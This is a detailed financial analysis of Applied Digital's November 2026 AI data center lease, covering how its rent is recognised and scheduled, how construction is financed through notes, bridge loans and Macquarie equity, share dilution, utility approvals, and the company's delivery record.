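The lease could bring in some money earlier if the tenant hires Applied Digital to fit out the halls. Applied Digital recorded $152.4 million of fit-out revenue from March to May 2026, just before it opened the first 75 MW of its second AI building. Fit-out fees would probably be in addition to the $5.4 billion, but the new tenant may not want the service.

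### Why reported revenue can differ from the rent collected

The US accounting standard for leases, ASC 842, generally requires a landlord to report fixed rent in equal annual amounts over the lease term, even if the tenant pays less at the start and more later. This is called straight-line recognition. The lease term includes renewal years only if the tenant is reasonably certain to renew. The landlord reports electricity reimbursements and any rent increases tied to future inflation as they arise, rather than spreading them over the term.

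For the new lease, that means about $300 million of reported revenue in each full year. If rent rises by 3% a year, as the two published totals suggest it might, Applied Digital would collect about $231 million in the first year. The table shows how the two amounts would move apart and then come back together.

| Lease year | Reported revenue | Rent collected | Reported so far but not yet collected |
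|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 million | $231 million | $69 million |
| 5 | $300 million | $260 million | $276 million |
| 9 | $300 million | $292 million | $357 million |
| 10 | $300 million | $301 million | $356 million |
| 18 | $300 million | $381 million | $0 |

Annual cash rent overtakes reported revenue in year ten. By then, Applied Digital would have more than $350 million on its balance sheet in rent it has reported but not received. It would collect that money over the rest of the term if the tenant stays and keeps paying.

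If the rent is level instead, Applied Digital would both report and collect $300 million a year. Reported revenue would be the same in either case, so investors can't use it to tell whether the lease has an escalator.

These figures assume that Applied Digital classes the contract as an operating lease, in which the landlord keeps the building on its own books. The company appears to class the lease on its first AI building this way, because it reports rent from that building and still depreciates it. If a lease used up most of a building's life or value, the landlord would mainly report interest income instead of rent.

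Results from that first building fit the straight-line method. The lease note in Applied Digital's 2025 annual report, reproduced by edgar.tools, lists $6.76 billion of payments under the first two CoreWeave leases. That averages $1.80 million per megawatt a year, or about $45 million a quarter for a 100 MW building. At the lower starting rent, CoreWeave would have paid about $36 million a quarter. Applied Digital reported $44.1 million in rent for March to May 2026, so nearly a fifth of it was probably not yet payable. This assumes both leases charge the same rent per megawatt.

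### When the payments fall due

Delivery is planned for the first half of 2028, and Applied Digital's fiscal 2028 ends on May 31 of that year. If the whole building opened on January 1, the lease would add about $125 million to reported revenue in fiscal 2028. If it opened in June, the lease would add nothing until fiscal 2029.

Handing over the building in stages would push more of the rent into later years. If it had six 25 MW halls, like CoreWeave's, and one opened on the first of each month from April 2028, reported revenue would be about $13 million in fiscal 2028, $275 million in fiscal 2029, and the full $300 million a year from fiscal 2030.

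The table shows that example alongside the payments due under the earlier leases. The figures for those leases come from the company's October 7 quarterly filing, as Prior reports them, except for fiscal 2030 and 2031, which are the total minus the other rows.

| Period | Earlier leases | New lease, rent rising 3% a year | New lease, level rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 to May 2027 | $468 million | $0 | $0 |
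| Fiscal 2028 | $1.58 billion | $10 million | $13 million |
| Fiscal 2029 | $2.36 billion | $212 million | $275 million |
| Fiscal 2030 and 2031 together | about $4.7 billion | $482 million | $600 million |
| After May 2031 | $26.6 billion | $4.7 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Total | $35.7 billion | $5.4 billion | $5.4 billion |

About 75% of the money from the earlier leases is due after May 2031. For the new lease, the share would be 84% to 87%, because it starts later and runs longer.

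The filing lists minimum lease payments, the fixed rent that tenants owe under signed leases. The $6.76 billion total matches the base terms alone. Read literally, the 2025 lease note would also include renewals that only the tenant can choose, but the total is far too small for that.

The amounts in the schedule are more certain than the dates, because rent starts late if a building opens late. The timing matters most in fiscal 2028, when $1.58 billion is due. CoreWeave's leases can account for only about $0.6 billion of that, so roughly $1 billion has to come from hyperscaler buildings that had not opened by November 2026.

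In 2025, Applied Digital expected the CoreWeave leases to bring in $81.2 million in fiscal 2026. It reported $99.8 million of base rent, which is about $80 million in cash after removing the effect of straight-line recognition. The first building's rent therefore seems to have arrived roughly on schedule. This is the company's only completed test so far, and fiscal 2028 will be a harder one because it depends on several campuses at once.

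### What Applied Digital earns now

Applied Digital reported revenue of $341.9 million for the quarter from June to August 2026, but Scott points out that only $65.8 million of it was base rent. The table compares that quarter with the one before.

| Source of revenue | March to May 2026 | June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rent from AI data centers | $44.1 million | $65.8 million |
| Fit-out work for tenants | $152.4 million | $183.5 million |
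| Costs passed on to tenants, mainly electricity | $6.5 million | about $13.3 million |
| Bitcoin hosting | $37.3 million | } about $79.3 million together |
| ChronoScale, the cloud business | about $18.3 million | |
| Total | $258.7 million | $341.9 million |

The $13.3 million is the AI data center segment's $262.6 million minus rent and fit-out. The $79.3 million is everything outside that segment. Bitcoin hosting was already running at full capacity in May, so most of the increase outside the segment probably came from ChronoScale.

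Fit-out made up 54% of revenue and base rent 19%, but rent contributes much more to profit. At the previous quarter's margins of about 4.5% on fit-out and 90% on base rent, the latest quarter's rent would have yielded a profit of about $60 million and fit-out about $8 million, before depreciation, overheads and interest.

Large swings in fit-out revenue also make total revenue hard to interpret. Analysts had expected about $125 million for the quarter, according to *Will Applied Digital Fall on Q1 Earnings Tonight After Sinking 6% Intraday?* (Richmond, 2026). Base rent, passed-on costs and a typical quarter of bitcoin hosting come to about $116 million, so the forecast probably allowed for very little fit-out work. The company beat the forecast by a wide margin, but mostly with fit-out revenue that will end when the work is finished.

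Even the growth rate depends on which business lines are counted. Pawar (2026), in *Applied Digital Corporation Q1 FY2027 Earnings*, gives growth of 322% from $80.9 million a year earlier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Digital beats Q1 2027 expectations with 432% revenue surge* (2026) implies a starting figure of about $64 million. The $64 million figure probably excludes the cloud business, which Applied Digital was then planning to sell.

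Base rent should rise quickly. The $65.8 million is about the rent on 100 MW for a full quarter plus 75 MW for two months. By the October 7 earnings call, the company had 250 MW in operation, which at the same rate would bring in about $110 million in a full quarter. Scott reports that executives expected to open more than 600 MW over the following 12 months, compared with 250 MW in the previous 12.

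In July, management also set a target for net operating income, its measure of rent minus a building's unreimbursed running costs. Quartr's *Applied Digital (APLD) Q4 2026 earnings summary* gives the target as a "run rate" of $1 billion within a year. A run rate scales a recent period's income up to a full year, so the company could reach the target without having earned $1 billion in any 12 months. At current rents and margins, it would need about 640 MW in operation to do so. Net operating income is based on reported rent, so it includes some money that tenants have yet to pay.

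### Is contracted revenue as good as income?

Applied Digital presents its leases as dependable future income. Scott reports that Cummins told CNBC in November that the company earns the difference between its customers' yields and its borrowing costs "in locked in contracts". JSA, the company's media agency, called the Polaris Forge 3 lease "guaranteed, take-or-pay contracted revenue". Asianet Newsable was more modest about the Delta Forge 2 lease, writing that revenue from investment-grade tenants reinforced "long-term demand visibility".

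Others are more skeptical. Prior writes that the $41 billion is "potential income rather than assured revenue" until most of the capacity is earning rent. Before the October results, Richmond asked whether the signed leases were becoming recurring income or were "just a very expensive promise".

The leases set the base rent for 15 or 18 years, so anyone who knows when the buildings will open can estimate it years ahead. According to Scott, analysts expect sales to more than triple between fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2028, which would take them above $1.8 billion. The $1.58 billion of minimum payments would make up most of that. But the forecast probably relies on the same opening dates, so it is weak evidence that the rent will arrive on time.

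The contracted revenue is not fully guaranteed. Take-or-pay doesn't help if Applied Digital fails to finish the building, and some tenants may be able to leave after a long enough delay.

Prior is right about that risk, but "potential income" describes the renewals better than it describes the base terms. A tenant can decline a renewal much more freely than it can refuse to pay 18 years of rent on a building delivered as agreed.

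If payments are spread evenly through fiscal 2029, the October schedule implies that Applied Digital will collect about $3.4 billion of its contracted rent by the end of December 2028. That is just under 10% of the total, but more than five times the company's revenue in fiscal 2026. The stronger criticism in Scott's September headline, that the company collects "almost none" of its contracted rent before 2029, is therefore an exaggeration.

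The risk to the contracted revenue also varies by building. The 250 MW already operating is covered by the first two CoreWeave leases, on which about $6.6 billion is still due. That rent no longer depends on construction, but CoreWeave is the one tenant below investment grade. The remaining $34.5 billion or so, about 84% of the total, includes the new lease. Most of it is due from more creditworthy tenants, but Applied Digital has to finish their buildings first.

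## How the construction is paid for

Finishing those buildings takes far more money than Applied Digital earns. In the year to May 31, 2026, it spent $2.87 billion on property and equipment, while its operations generated $89.7 million in cash, about 3% of that amount. Spending has since accelerated, to about $2.07 billion from June to August 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.

Investors and lenders supplied the rest. According to its annual report, Applied Digital raised about $7.8 billion that year. It borrowed $4.96 billion (64%), received $1.83 billion (23%) from Macquarie Asset Management, and raised about $1.0 billion (13%) by selling preferred and common stock.

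These sources tend to come in at different stages of a project. Applied Digital starts with its own cash and small early loans, and Macquarie adds equity. A bridge facility, a short-term loan, then pays for construction until the company can raise long-term debt. That debt is project financing, meaning lenders have a claim on one building or campus and expect to be repaid from its rent.

### Why lenders want a signed lease

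A take-or-pay lease is valuable to a lender because it obliges the tenant to pay rent for years after the loan is due. A half-built data center in rural North Dakota would be worth little if the lender had to take it over and sell it. At a 7% discount rate, the base rent under the November lease has a present value of at least $2.86 billion, well above the roughly $1.6 billion that Applied Digital might borrow for the building.

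One of Applied Digital's early loans shows how much lenders care about a signed lease. In September 2025, a Macquarie affiliate lent the company $50 million at 8% for land and equipment at Polaris Forge 2, which had no tenant yet. If Applied Digital had not signed a 200 MW lease by October 31, the whole loan would have fallen due on February 1, 2026. It signed about ten days before the deadline and repaid the loan in late November. The lender had to receive at least $1.10 for every dollar lent, however early the company repaid, so 80 days of borrowing cost at least $5 million, much more than the 8% interest alone.

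A second loan from the same lender, for up to $100 million toward a new project, had a similar deadline of April 18, 2026. If the project was Delta Forge 1, Applied Digital signed its leases there a few days after that deadline. The company repaid the loan in May.

The signed Polaris Forge 2 lease allowed Applied Digital to borrow $2.15 billion for the campus, 43 times the size of the first loan. The money stayed in escrow from March 10 to June 18, 2026, until the company had an agreement for the electricity. About $40 million of interest accrued during that period, before subtracting any earnings on the escrow account. The November lease also depends on utility arrangements, so lenders for the new building may well ask for the same protection.

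### What Macquarie gets

Applied Digital's partnership with Macquarie Asset Management, the investment arm of the Australian financial group Macquarie, has a headline value of $5 billion, but the annual report describes most of that as a right to invest. Macquarie put in $112.5 million in October 2025 and could then add up to $4.9 billion. By the end of May 2026 it had invested $1.825 billion in four installments, leaving about $3.2 billion. If Macquarie has no separate obligation to invest the rest, the $5 billion is a maximum, like the $12.7 billion figure for the lease.

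The money goes into a subsidiary called APLD HPC TopCo 2, a holding company for data center projects. Macquarie receives preferred units, which pay a dividend before TopCo 2's ordinary owners get anything. It also receives ordinary equity at no extra charge, a share that started at 7.5% and had reached 13.5% by the end of May. Macquarie therefore has the same indirect share of every building that TopCo 2 fully owns. Applied Digital also gave Macquarie warrants for 2.4 million of the parent company's shares.

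According to the accounts, TopCo 2 added $62.7 million of dividends to Macquarie's balance in the year to May 2026 instead of paying them in cash. Given the dates of the four installments, that implies a dividend rate of roughly 13% a year. At that rate, the balance would grow by about $245 million over the following year, more than the new building's first-year rent, assuming the lease has a 3% escalator.

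Macquarie's money costs nearly twice as much as debt at 7%. In exchange, Macquarie ranks behind the lenders and has so far let its dividends accumulate, which makes it easier for Applied Digital to borrow the rest.

### The two bridge loans

In May 2026, Applied Digital (2026) announced a $300 million bridge facility, led by Goldman Sachs, for the third building at Polaris Forge 1. It had a term of 364 days and an interest rate 2.75 percentage points above SOFR (the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, a benchmark for overnight loans in the United States). The parent company guaranteed the full amount. Applied Digital repaid the facility after about six weeks with money from selling long-term notes.

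The November facility is also a 364-day loan of $300 million, but its interest rate is SOFR plus 3 percentage points. It is for Delta Forge 1, which Applied Digital leased out in April, not for the newly leased building. The company signed the loan on November 20 and announced it on November 23, minutes before it announced the new lease.

Applied Digital began replacing this loan after 17 days. According to secwatch.observer's *Applied Digital subsidiary proposes $1.49B senior secured notes due 2031* (2026), an automated summary of a December 7 SEC filing, a subsidiary plans to sell $1.49 billion of notes. The proceeds would repay the bridge facility and fund a 150 MW building at Delta Forge 1.

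According to the summary, the building's tenant is a subsidiary of Meta Platforms, Facebook's owner. The same hyperscaler leased Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 2, so Meta appears to be the customer behind 56% of Applied Digital's contracted revenue before the November lease. Meta may also be the tenant in that lease, but the evidence is still weak.

### The long-term notes

Applied Digital has financed its projects mostly by selling notes, which are bonds sold privately to large investors. A separate subsidiary issues each set of notes, and the investors have a claim on that subsidiary's buildings and rent. The parent company guarantees only that it will finish the construction.

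| Date | Buildings and tenant | Amount | Interest rate | Debt per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 20, 2025 | First two at Polaris Forge 1 (250 MW), CoreWeave | $2.35 billion | 9.25% | $9.4 million |
| March 10, 2026 | Polaris Forge 2 (200 MW), reportedly Oracle | $2.15 billion | 6.75% | $10.8 million |
| June 16, 2026 | Third at Polaris Forge 1 (150 MW), CoreWeave | $1.59 billion | 7.00% | $10.6 million |
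| Proposed December 7, 2026 | One at Delta Forge 1 (150 MW), Meta subsidiary | $1.49 billion | not yet set | $9.9 million |

Oracle's name comes from crypto.news' *applied digital lines up 300m bridge loan*, not from Applied Digital.

The rate fell by 2.5 points between November and March, when the tenant behind the notes changed from CoreWeave to an investment-grade company. Applied Digital said in July that an investment-grade tenant had made its borrowing cheaper. That plausibly explains part of the drop, but it can't explain all of it, because the June notes rely on CoreWeave's rent and pay only 7%.

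Applied Digital sold the November notes for 97 cents on the dollar, the March notes for 98 cents and the June notes at full price. Allowing for those discounts, the November notes cost it about 10% a year, the March notes about 7.25% and the June notes about 7%.

Investors may have become more comfortable with the company. By June, its first AI building had been open for eight months. On June 5, the company also agreed with CoreWeave to transfer the lease on what appears to be the same building to a CoreWeave subsidiary if that subsidiary obtains an investment-grade rating (Applied Digital, 2026).

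### What a 150 MW building costs

The summary of *Applied Digital Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*, from October 2025, puts the cost of the company's earlier 300 MW project, Polaris Forge 2, at $3 billion, or $10 million per megawatt. At that rate, the new 150 MW building would cost $1.5 billion.

This is probably too low, because the company has since borrowed $10.8 million per megawatt leased there. The 300 MW may be grid-connected power, which at the usual ratio would support about 210 MW of critical IT load. If the whole $3 billion is for the 200 MW the tenant leased, the cost is $15 million per megawatt, and a 150 MW building would cost $2.25 billion.

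The note sales suggest a cost between those two figures. If debt pays for 80% of each building, the amounts borrowed imply a cost of $11.8 million to $13.4 million per megawatt, or about $1.8 billion to $2.0 billion for 150 MW. Some of the borrowed money goes into reserves and fees, so construction should cost somewhat less.

At a construction cost of $2 billion, the first-year yield on cost would be about 10.5% if rent starts at $231 million and rises 3% a year, or about 13.7% if it stays at $300 million a year. Both figures assume the company keeps 91% of the rent after running costs, as it did at its first building. They fit Wes Cummins's description of yields in the low double digits. A 10% cost overrun would lower the 10.5% yield to about 9.5%, and the parent company would have to cover the overrun if it gave the usual completion guarantee.

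### What happens when interest rates change

Cummins's case for the business is that Applied Digital earns those yields on buildings it finances at about 7%. The table applies this to a $2 billion building with $1.6 billion of debt, at interest rates of 7% and 9.25%, the rate the company paid in November 2025. It assumes that Macquarie provides the other $400 million and accrues 13% on it. All amounts are illustrative and cover the first full year.

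| | Rent starts at $231 million, debt at 7% | Same rent, debt at 9.25% | Level rent of $300 million, debt at 7% | Same rent, debt at 9.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent after running costs | $210 million | $210 million | $273 million | $273 million |
| Interest | $112 million | $148 million | $112 million | $148 million |
| Macquarie's dividend | $52 million | $52 million | $52 million | $52 million |
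| Left over | $46 million | $10 million | $109 million | $73 million |

At the lower starting rent, the higher interest rate removes more than three-quarters of what is left. Macquarie would also own part of that remainder through its ordinary equity. Applied Digital could keep more by providing some of the $400 million itself, but it would need to raise the cash, possibly by selling shares.

The table leaves out repayment of the loan. In fiscal 2029, Applied Digital has to repay $291 million of principal, equal to about 6.5% of the first two note issues. On a $1.6 billion loan, the same percentage would be just over $100 million a year. With the lower starting rent and 7% debt, that would use up everything left after interest, even before Macquarie's dividend. Repaying debt increases the owners' stake in the building, but shareholders might see little cash from the building in its early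 years.

Applied Digital has also locked in its rent for much longer than its interest rates. The new lease runs for 18 years, while the existing notes last about five. About $4.2 billion of the $5.3 billion in principal that the company owed at the end of May falls due in fiscal 2031, and the June notes mature two weeks after that year ends. The company will almost certainly have to refinance most of this debt. A five-year loan for the new building would come due with well over a decade left on the lease. If Applied Digital still owed $1.3 billion then and refinanced at 9.25% instead of 7%, it would pay another $29 million a year in interest.

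Refinancing could also work in the company's favor, because a finished building with an investment-grade tenant is safer than a construction site, and lenders may charge less for the second loan than for the first. The rent is fixed by contract, as Cummins says, but the difference between yield and borrowing cost is fixed only until the notes mature.

### Who gets paid before shareholders

Rent from a building passes through several layers before any of it belongs to Applied Digital's common shareholders:

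1. The building's own lenders have the first claim on its rent.
2. Macquarie's preferred units come next, if the building belongs to TopCo 2.
3. TopCo 2's ordinary owners share what remains, so Macquarie takes 13.5% and Applied Digital 86.5%.
4. Applied Digital then has its own lenders to pay. They include the holders of convertible notes, which it sold for $450 million in fiscal 2025, and the banks behind a credit line of up to $550 million at SOFR plus 2.25 points.
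5. Preferred shareholders rank just ahead of common shareholders. The preferred stock was worth about $63 million on the May balance sheet, and the company sold another $150 million of it in June.

The credit line doesn't compete with project lenders for the same collateral. Its claim is mainly on assets outside the data center projects.

The company's results already show the effect on shareholders. Pawar reports that Applied Digital had a net loss of $184.1 million for June to August 2026, but that the loss for common shareholders was $237.1 million. Macquarie's dividend probably accounts for most of the $53 million difference. At 13%, the dividend would be about $60 million a quarter before subtracting Macquarie's share of TopCo 2's losses.

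### How much the company owes and still has to raise

On August 31, Applied Digital had $6.26 billion in long-term debt and $2.95 billion in cash. The debt had risen by about $1.3 billion in three months, almost exactly the amount of the June notes minus the bridge loan they replaced.

The cash would last a little over four months at the summer's rate of spending. Applied Digital probably can't spend all of it freely, because $2.6 billion of its $4.2 billion in cash was restricted at the end of May. Much of that was the $2.15 billion still in escrow for Polaris Forge 2.

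Published accounts of the quarter give two figures for interest, $77.4 million and $113.1 million. The larger is probably the total interest on the debt, since it is close to the $113.8 million that the three note issues should have accrued in those months. The smaller is probably the expense on the income statement, which would be lower because accounting rules add interest on money borrowed for construction to the cost of the building until it opens. The company may also subtract interest earned on its cash.

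The gap was even wider in the previous fiscal year. The first two note issues accrued about $148 million in interest, but net interest expense was $29.5 million. The annual report also lists $263.4 million of interest paid, which is hard to explain because the first payment on each issue was not due until after the year ended. As buildings open, more of the interest will appear as an expense, even if the company borrows nothing more.

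Total interest on the debt raised by the end of June should be about $480 million in fiscal 2027, or roughly 90% of the about $530 million in base rent expected that year. Part of it may be paid from reserves. The proposed Delta Forge 1 notes, for example, would set money aside for debt payments. Interest should be a much smaller share of rent in fiscal 2028, when $1.58 billion of rent is due, but only if the buildings open on time and new borrowing doesn't grow as fast as rent.

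On November 2, about 800 MW of the company's leased capacity still had no construction funding. This is consistent with the note sales, which cover 600 MW of the 1,410 MW leased by then, leaving 810 MW unfunded at Delta Forge 1, Polaris Forge 3 and Delta Forge 2. The new 150 MW lease raised the unfunded capacity to 960 MW, and it will return to 810 MW if the December notes sell.

At the costs estimated above, those 810 MW would require almost $11 billion, including about $8 billion to $9 billion of debt. Applied Digital has already paid for some early work, so the remaining cost is lower. The $3.2 billion that Macquarie may still choose to invest would cover the equity. Applied Digital has promised to arrange more financing in early 2027, about a year before the new building is due.

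### How many new shares investors should expect

Applied Digital has also paid for construction by issuing shares. The number of shares outstanding rose from about 225 million in May 2025 to 288 million a year later and 297 million by the end of August 2026. Someone who held 1% of the company in May 2025 and bought no more shares would have owned about 0.76% by that August.

Most of the increase came from Series G preferred stock. Applied Digital can require a group of investors to buy this stock, and they can then convert it into common shares. In fiscal 2026, the company raised $815 million this way, and investors converted their Series G stock into 51 million common shares. Applied Digital sold another 15.3 million shares directly on the market for $196 million.

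The lower the share price, the more shares Applied Digital must issue for each dollar it raises. In June 2026, investors converted some of the stock at about $45.50 a share. A $150 million sale would create about 3.4 million new shares at that price, but about 12.6 million, or 4% of the total, at the November 24 closing price of $12.22.

By the end of June, the company had sold a little over $1 billion of the $2 billion in stock that investors had agreed to buy. Raising the rest at $12.22 a share would add more than 75 million shares, about a quarter of those outstanding. Applied Digital has some control over this because it decides when to sell and can set a minimum conversion price. But a high minimum would make the stock hard to sell after a fall in the share price. Macquarie's equity avoids most of this dilution at the parent company, though shareholders give up part of the campuses'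 income.

### Borrowing conditions at the end of 2026

The financing drew nearly as much attention as the lease. According to the headline of Scott's article, financing costs overshadowed the deal, and Insider Monkey titled its article *Applied Digital’s $5.4 Billion AI Lease Puts Construction Financing in Focus* (2026).

The company's own loans offer some evidence that credit had tightened. The November bridge facility costs a quarter of a percentage point more over SOFR than the one in May, which adds only $750,000 a year on $300 million. But the November building's tenant is a Meta subsidiary instead of CoreWeave, and a stronger tenant should have lowered the rate. Lenders may therefore have become more cautious about AI construction or about Applied Digital itself. Two short-term loans are weak evidence, though, and they could differ in fees or guarantees.

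The December notes will be a better test because they are large, long-term and backed by one of the company's strongest tenants. A rate near 7% would support Cummins's model. Each percentage point above that would add about $15 million a year in interest on that building, and more than $80 million a year if it applied to all the debt the company still needs for the other 810 MW.

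## What must be built and approved before 2028

Even with financing, Applied Digital needs permits, a large supply of electricity and well over a year of construction before the new tenant owes rent. Delivery is planned for the first half of 2028, which leaves little time beyond construction, so the company has to secure the permits and electricity before or during construction.

### From signed lease to first rent

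A new campus usually goes through these steps:

1. Applied Digital secures the land, and the local government zones it for industry and issues building permits.
2. The company signs a service agreement with an electric utility, and the regional grid operator studies whether the network can carry the extra load.
3. The state's utility regulator approves the agreement, and often the new power lines too.
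4. The utility builds a substation, where large transformers lower the voltage of the incoming power.
5. Contractors put up the building and install backup generators, electrical equipment and cooling.
6. Engineers test the systems under load, typically with heaters standing in for the tenant's computers. Applied Digital then declares that part of the building "ready for service" and hands it over.

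Construction and approvals overlapped at Polaris Forge 2, near Harwood, North Dakota. The city's planning board and council approved the project in September 2025 after contentious hearings, according to Route Fifty's *Controversial data center moves forward in eastern North Dakota* (2025). A photograph in Beach (2026), *Power project for AI data center gets North Dakota agency approval*, shows that builders had enclosed some sections by March 4, 2026. The state's Public Service Commission didn't approve the substation and power line until April, and the electricity agreement wasn't in place until June. The overlap saved months, but it meant Applied Digital was spending heavily on a building before its grid connection was approved.

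The grid connection usually takes longest. In 2025, large power transformers typically took two to three years to arrive, and a new transmission line can take longer. A transformer ordered on the day of the November announcement might not arrive until 2029. To deliver in early 2028, Applied Digital or its utility must already have ordered or reserved the main equipment, or have spare capacity at an existing substation. According to Quartr's *Applied Digital (APLD) Investor presentation summary*, the company tells investors that it has long-term supply partnerships. It is unclear what they cover.

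This equipment costs little compared with the losses it can cause if it is late. The Harwood substation and its 1.74 miles of line cost $110 million, according to KVRR's *North Dakota utility regulators approve power project for data center* (2026). That is about $0.55 million per megawatt leased there, less than 5% of what a building costs per megawatt. Minnkota Power Cooperative will own the equipment, but Applied Digital pays for it up front.

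### Power for Polaris Forge 3

Polaris Forge 3, near Center, North Dakota, gives the most detailed public view of the power step. On June 17, 2026, an Applied Digital subsidiary agreed to buy electricity for the campus from Montana-Dakota Utilities, part of MDU Resources. The utility redacted the prices when it filed the contract, in Montana-Dakota Utilities' *Approval of an Electric Service Agreement* (2026), but most of the conditions for starting service are public:

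- The Public Service Commission has to approve the agreement and allow it to run for 15 years.
- The commission also has to grant a certificate that lets Montana-Dakota serve the site.
- The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid across much of the central United States, has to approve a study of the new load.
- The utility has to finish enough of the connection to deliver power.

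If the conditions are still unmet on July 31, 2028, either side can generally end the agreement with 30 days' notice.

The 15-year term matters because the tenant's lease is just as long. When the North Dakota Public Service Commission last amended Applied Digital's power agreement at Ellendale, in its *Order* (2025), the agreement was due to expire in August 2030, about a decade before CoreWeave's leases there end.

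MISO approved the study by early July. In testimony filed with Montana-Dakota Utilities' *Application for Permanent Authority* (2026), Darcy Neigum, the utility's vice president of energy supply, described the work the study requires. The campus has asked for up to 430 MW for two buildings. The utility can start serving it once it builds a new 345-kilovolt switching substation and changes the automatic protection on an existing line. The rest of the work, which includes about 15 miles of new transmission line, will not be complete until 2029. The total cost is about $110 million, as at Harwood, but here Applied Digital would pay through charges under a separate agreement with the utility.

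Applied Digital expects the campus to begin operating in August 2027, according to Montana-Dakota Utilities (2026). Neigum doesn't specify how much power the campus can draw before the 2029 work is finished. If the limit is well below 430 MW, the second building might have to open late or run below capacity.

Opposition from local electric cooperatives is a more immediate obstacle. News From The States reported that Innovative Energy Alliance, a group that includes Roughrider Electric, had told the commission it would protest the utility's request to serve the site. When two suppliers could serve the same customer, the commission weighs ten factors, including the customer's preference, existing lines nearby and the risk of wasteful duplication.

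Montana-Dakota's case looks strong. Its 345-kilovolt line runs along the north side of the property. The nearest alternative that Neigum knows of is a 115-kilovolt line about three miles away, which could carry only part of the load. But Neigum has a stake in the outcome and admits not knowing how Roughrider would serve the campus. If Roughrider won, it would need its own grid study, and the August 2027 opening date would be hard to meet.

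A similar dispute at Ellendale gives an idea of the timing. Montana-Dakota first applied to serve Applied Digital there on September 16, 2022, and Dakota Valley Electric Cooperative protested three weeks later. The North Dakota Public Service Commission issued its decision the following February in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law and Order* (2023). The final approval, for a 180 MW service agreement, came on June 6, almost nine months after the application (MDU Resources, 2023). At that pace, Polaris Forge 3 would get its last approval in mid-March 2027, five months before it is supposed to open.

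The commission could also approve the agreement with changes, as it did with a later Ellendale contract. Montana-Dakota had planned to keep all of a transaction charge on Applied Digital's bill, but the North Dakota Public Service Commission's *Order* requires the utility to return 70% of that money to other North Dakota customers. Both sides would have to accept any changes to the Polaris Forge 3 agreement. It is unclear whether the commission has ruled on the agreement yet.

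Even after approval, Montana-Dakota can make the campus reduce its draw to an agreed level during grid emergencies, with no annual limit on how often or for how long. Applied Digital may make up the difference with its own generators. The North Dakota Governor's Office says a recent state law makes it easier to get approval for on-site backup power at data centers.

### Electricity rates at Delta Forge 1

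Applied Digital's ability to draw on the November bridge loan for Delta Forge 1 depends partly on Louisiana approving the electricity rates. The tenant probably pays for the electricity, so the rate should hardly affect Applied Digital's margin. The lender is more likely worried that the building could be finished without a power contract.

It is unclear whether Louisiana has approved the rates. If it hasn't, Applied Digital may have to use other funding to continue construction. The notes it proposed in December could provide that funding, but their buyers could ask for similar protection.

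Louisiana Economic Development's *Central Louisiana Secures $3.6 Billion Applied Digital AI Factory Campus* puts the first operations in mid-2027, which leaves little room for a long wait. The project's $3.6 billion cost works out to $12 million per megawatt leased, near the low end of the range implied by the company's borrowing.

### The delivery record at Polaris Forge 1

Polaris Forge 1 is the only AI campus where Applied Digital has delivered anything. The table compares what happened there with the dates the company gave in June 2025, as reported in Blackridge Research's *Applied Digital Inks 250 MW Agreement with CoreWeave* (2025).

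| Capacity | Expected in June 2025 | Ready for service |
|---|---|---|
| Building 1, first 50 MW | fourth quarter of 2025 | announced October 27, 2025 |
| Building 1, second 50 MW | fourth quarter of 2025 | announced November 24, 2025 |
| Building 2, first 75 MW | mid-2026 | June 30, 2026 |
| Building 2, second 75 MW | mid-2026 | between the end of July and October 7, 2026 |
| Building 3, 150 MW | 2027 | not yet due |

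The first building opened on time, as Applied Digital (2025) reported when it completed the handover. Converge Digest's *Applied Digital Brings 75 MW Phase Online* (2026) describes the first half of the second building as on schedule. The second half came one to three months later, which is a small delay only if "mid-2026" meant the whole building rather than the first handover.

This is a good record, but the first building was an easy test because Applied Digital gave the date only about five months before the opening, when much of the work must already have been done. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers, construction started on October 31, 2023. The building took about two years to start operating and almost 25 months to reach its full 100 MW, much longer than the 14 to 18 months that the company now quotes for a larger building.

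That comparison is a little unfair. Applied Digital had no lease with CoreWeave for the first 19 months, so it may have had little reason to hurry, and the building was its first for AI at this size. The second building is a better guide. It was already under construction in early June 2025 and wasn't completed for at least another 14 months, so it probably took close to 18 months or somewhat longer.

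Applied Digital had been running a bitcoin site in Ellendale for years and already bought power from Montana-Dakota, so neither building shows how quickly it can open a campus in a new state with an unfamiliar utility.

### How much is left to deliver

The November lease raises the leased capacity Applied Digital has yet to deliver from 1,160 MW to 1,310 MW, more than five times the capacity it has opened so far.

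| Campus | Still to deliver | Expected opening | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris Forge 1, third building | 150 MW | 2027 | may need a larger power agreement |
| Polaris Forge 2 | 200 MW | fully open in 2027 | grid connection approved in April 2026 |
| Delta Forge 1 | 300 MW | from mid-2027 | rates need state approval |
| Polaris Forge 3 | 300 MW | from August 2027 | agreement needs state approval |
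| Delta Forge 2 | 210 MW | from early 2028 | not disclosed |
| New lease | 150 MW | from the first half of 2028 | depends on utility arrangements |

The entry for the third building at Polaris Forge 1 is inferred from the Ellendale power agreements. In February 2025, the commission raised the limit on one of the two agreements from 225 MW to 350 MW. At the company's usual ratio of grid power to critical IT load, 350 MW is enough for about 245 MW of computers, almost exactly the capacity of the first two buildings. The other agreement, for 180 MW, matches the capacity of the bitcoin site. Applied Digital may well have arranged more power since then. If it hasn't, it needs another amendment, and the last one took five months to approve.

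The third building at Polaris Forge 1 and all of Polaris Forge 2 would provide 350 MW of the 600 MW or more that management expects to open in the 12 months from October 2026. The other 250 MW or more must come from Delta Forge 1 and Polaris Forge 3, because nothing else is due before 2028. Those are the two campuses whose electricity still needed state approval when Applied Digital made its plans public. A delay of a few months at either could cause the company to miss its target.

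Over the year to October 2026, the company delivered about 21 MW a month. It would need to triple that average, to about 63 MW a month, to complete all 1,310 MW by the end of June 2028. The last two projects only have to begin delivery by then, but completing all 1,310 MW by the end of 2028 would still require about 49 MW a month.

Standard designs make this more plausible than it sounds, because separate crews can work on several similar buildings at once. But the projects may compete for the same electricians, transformers and managers, so a problem at one could delay others.

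Applied Digital's plans beyond 2028 are just as demanding. Quartr's *Applied Digital Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026) gives the company's target as 3.5 to 4 GW in operation by the end of 2030, depending on demand and execution. If that refers to critical IT load, the company would have to bring an average of 64 to 74 MW online each month for more than four years.

### Local politics and the Harwood vote

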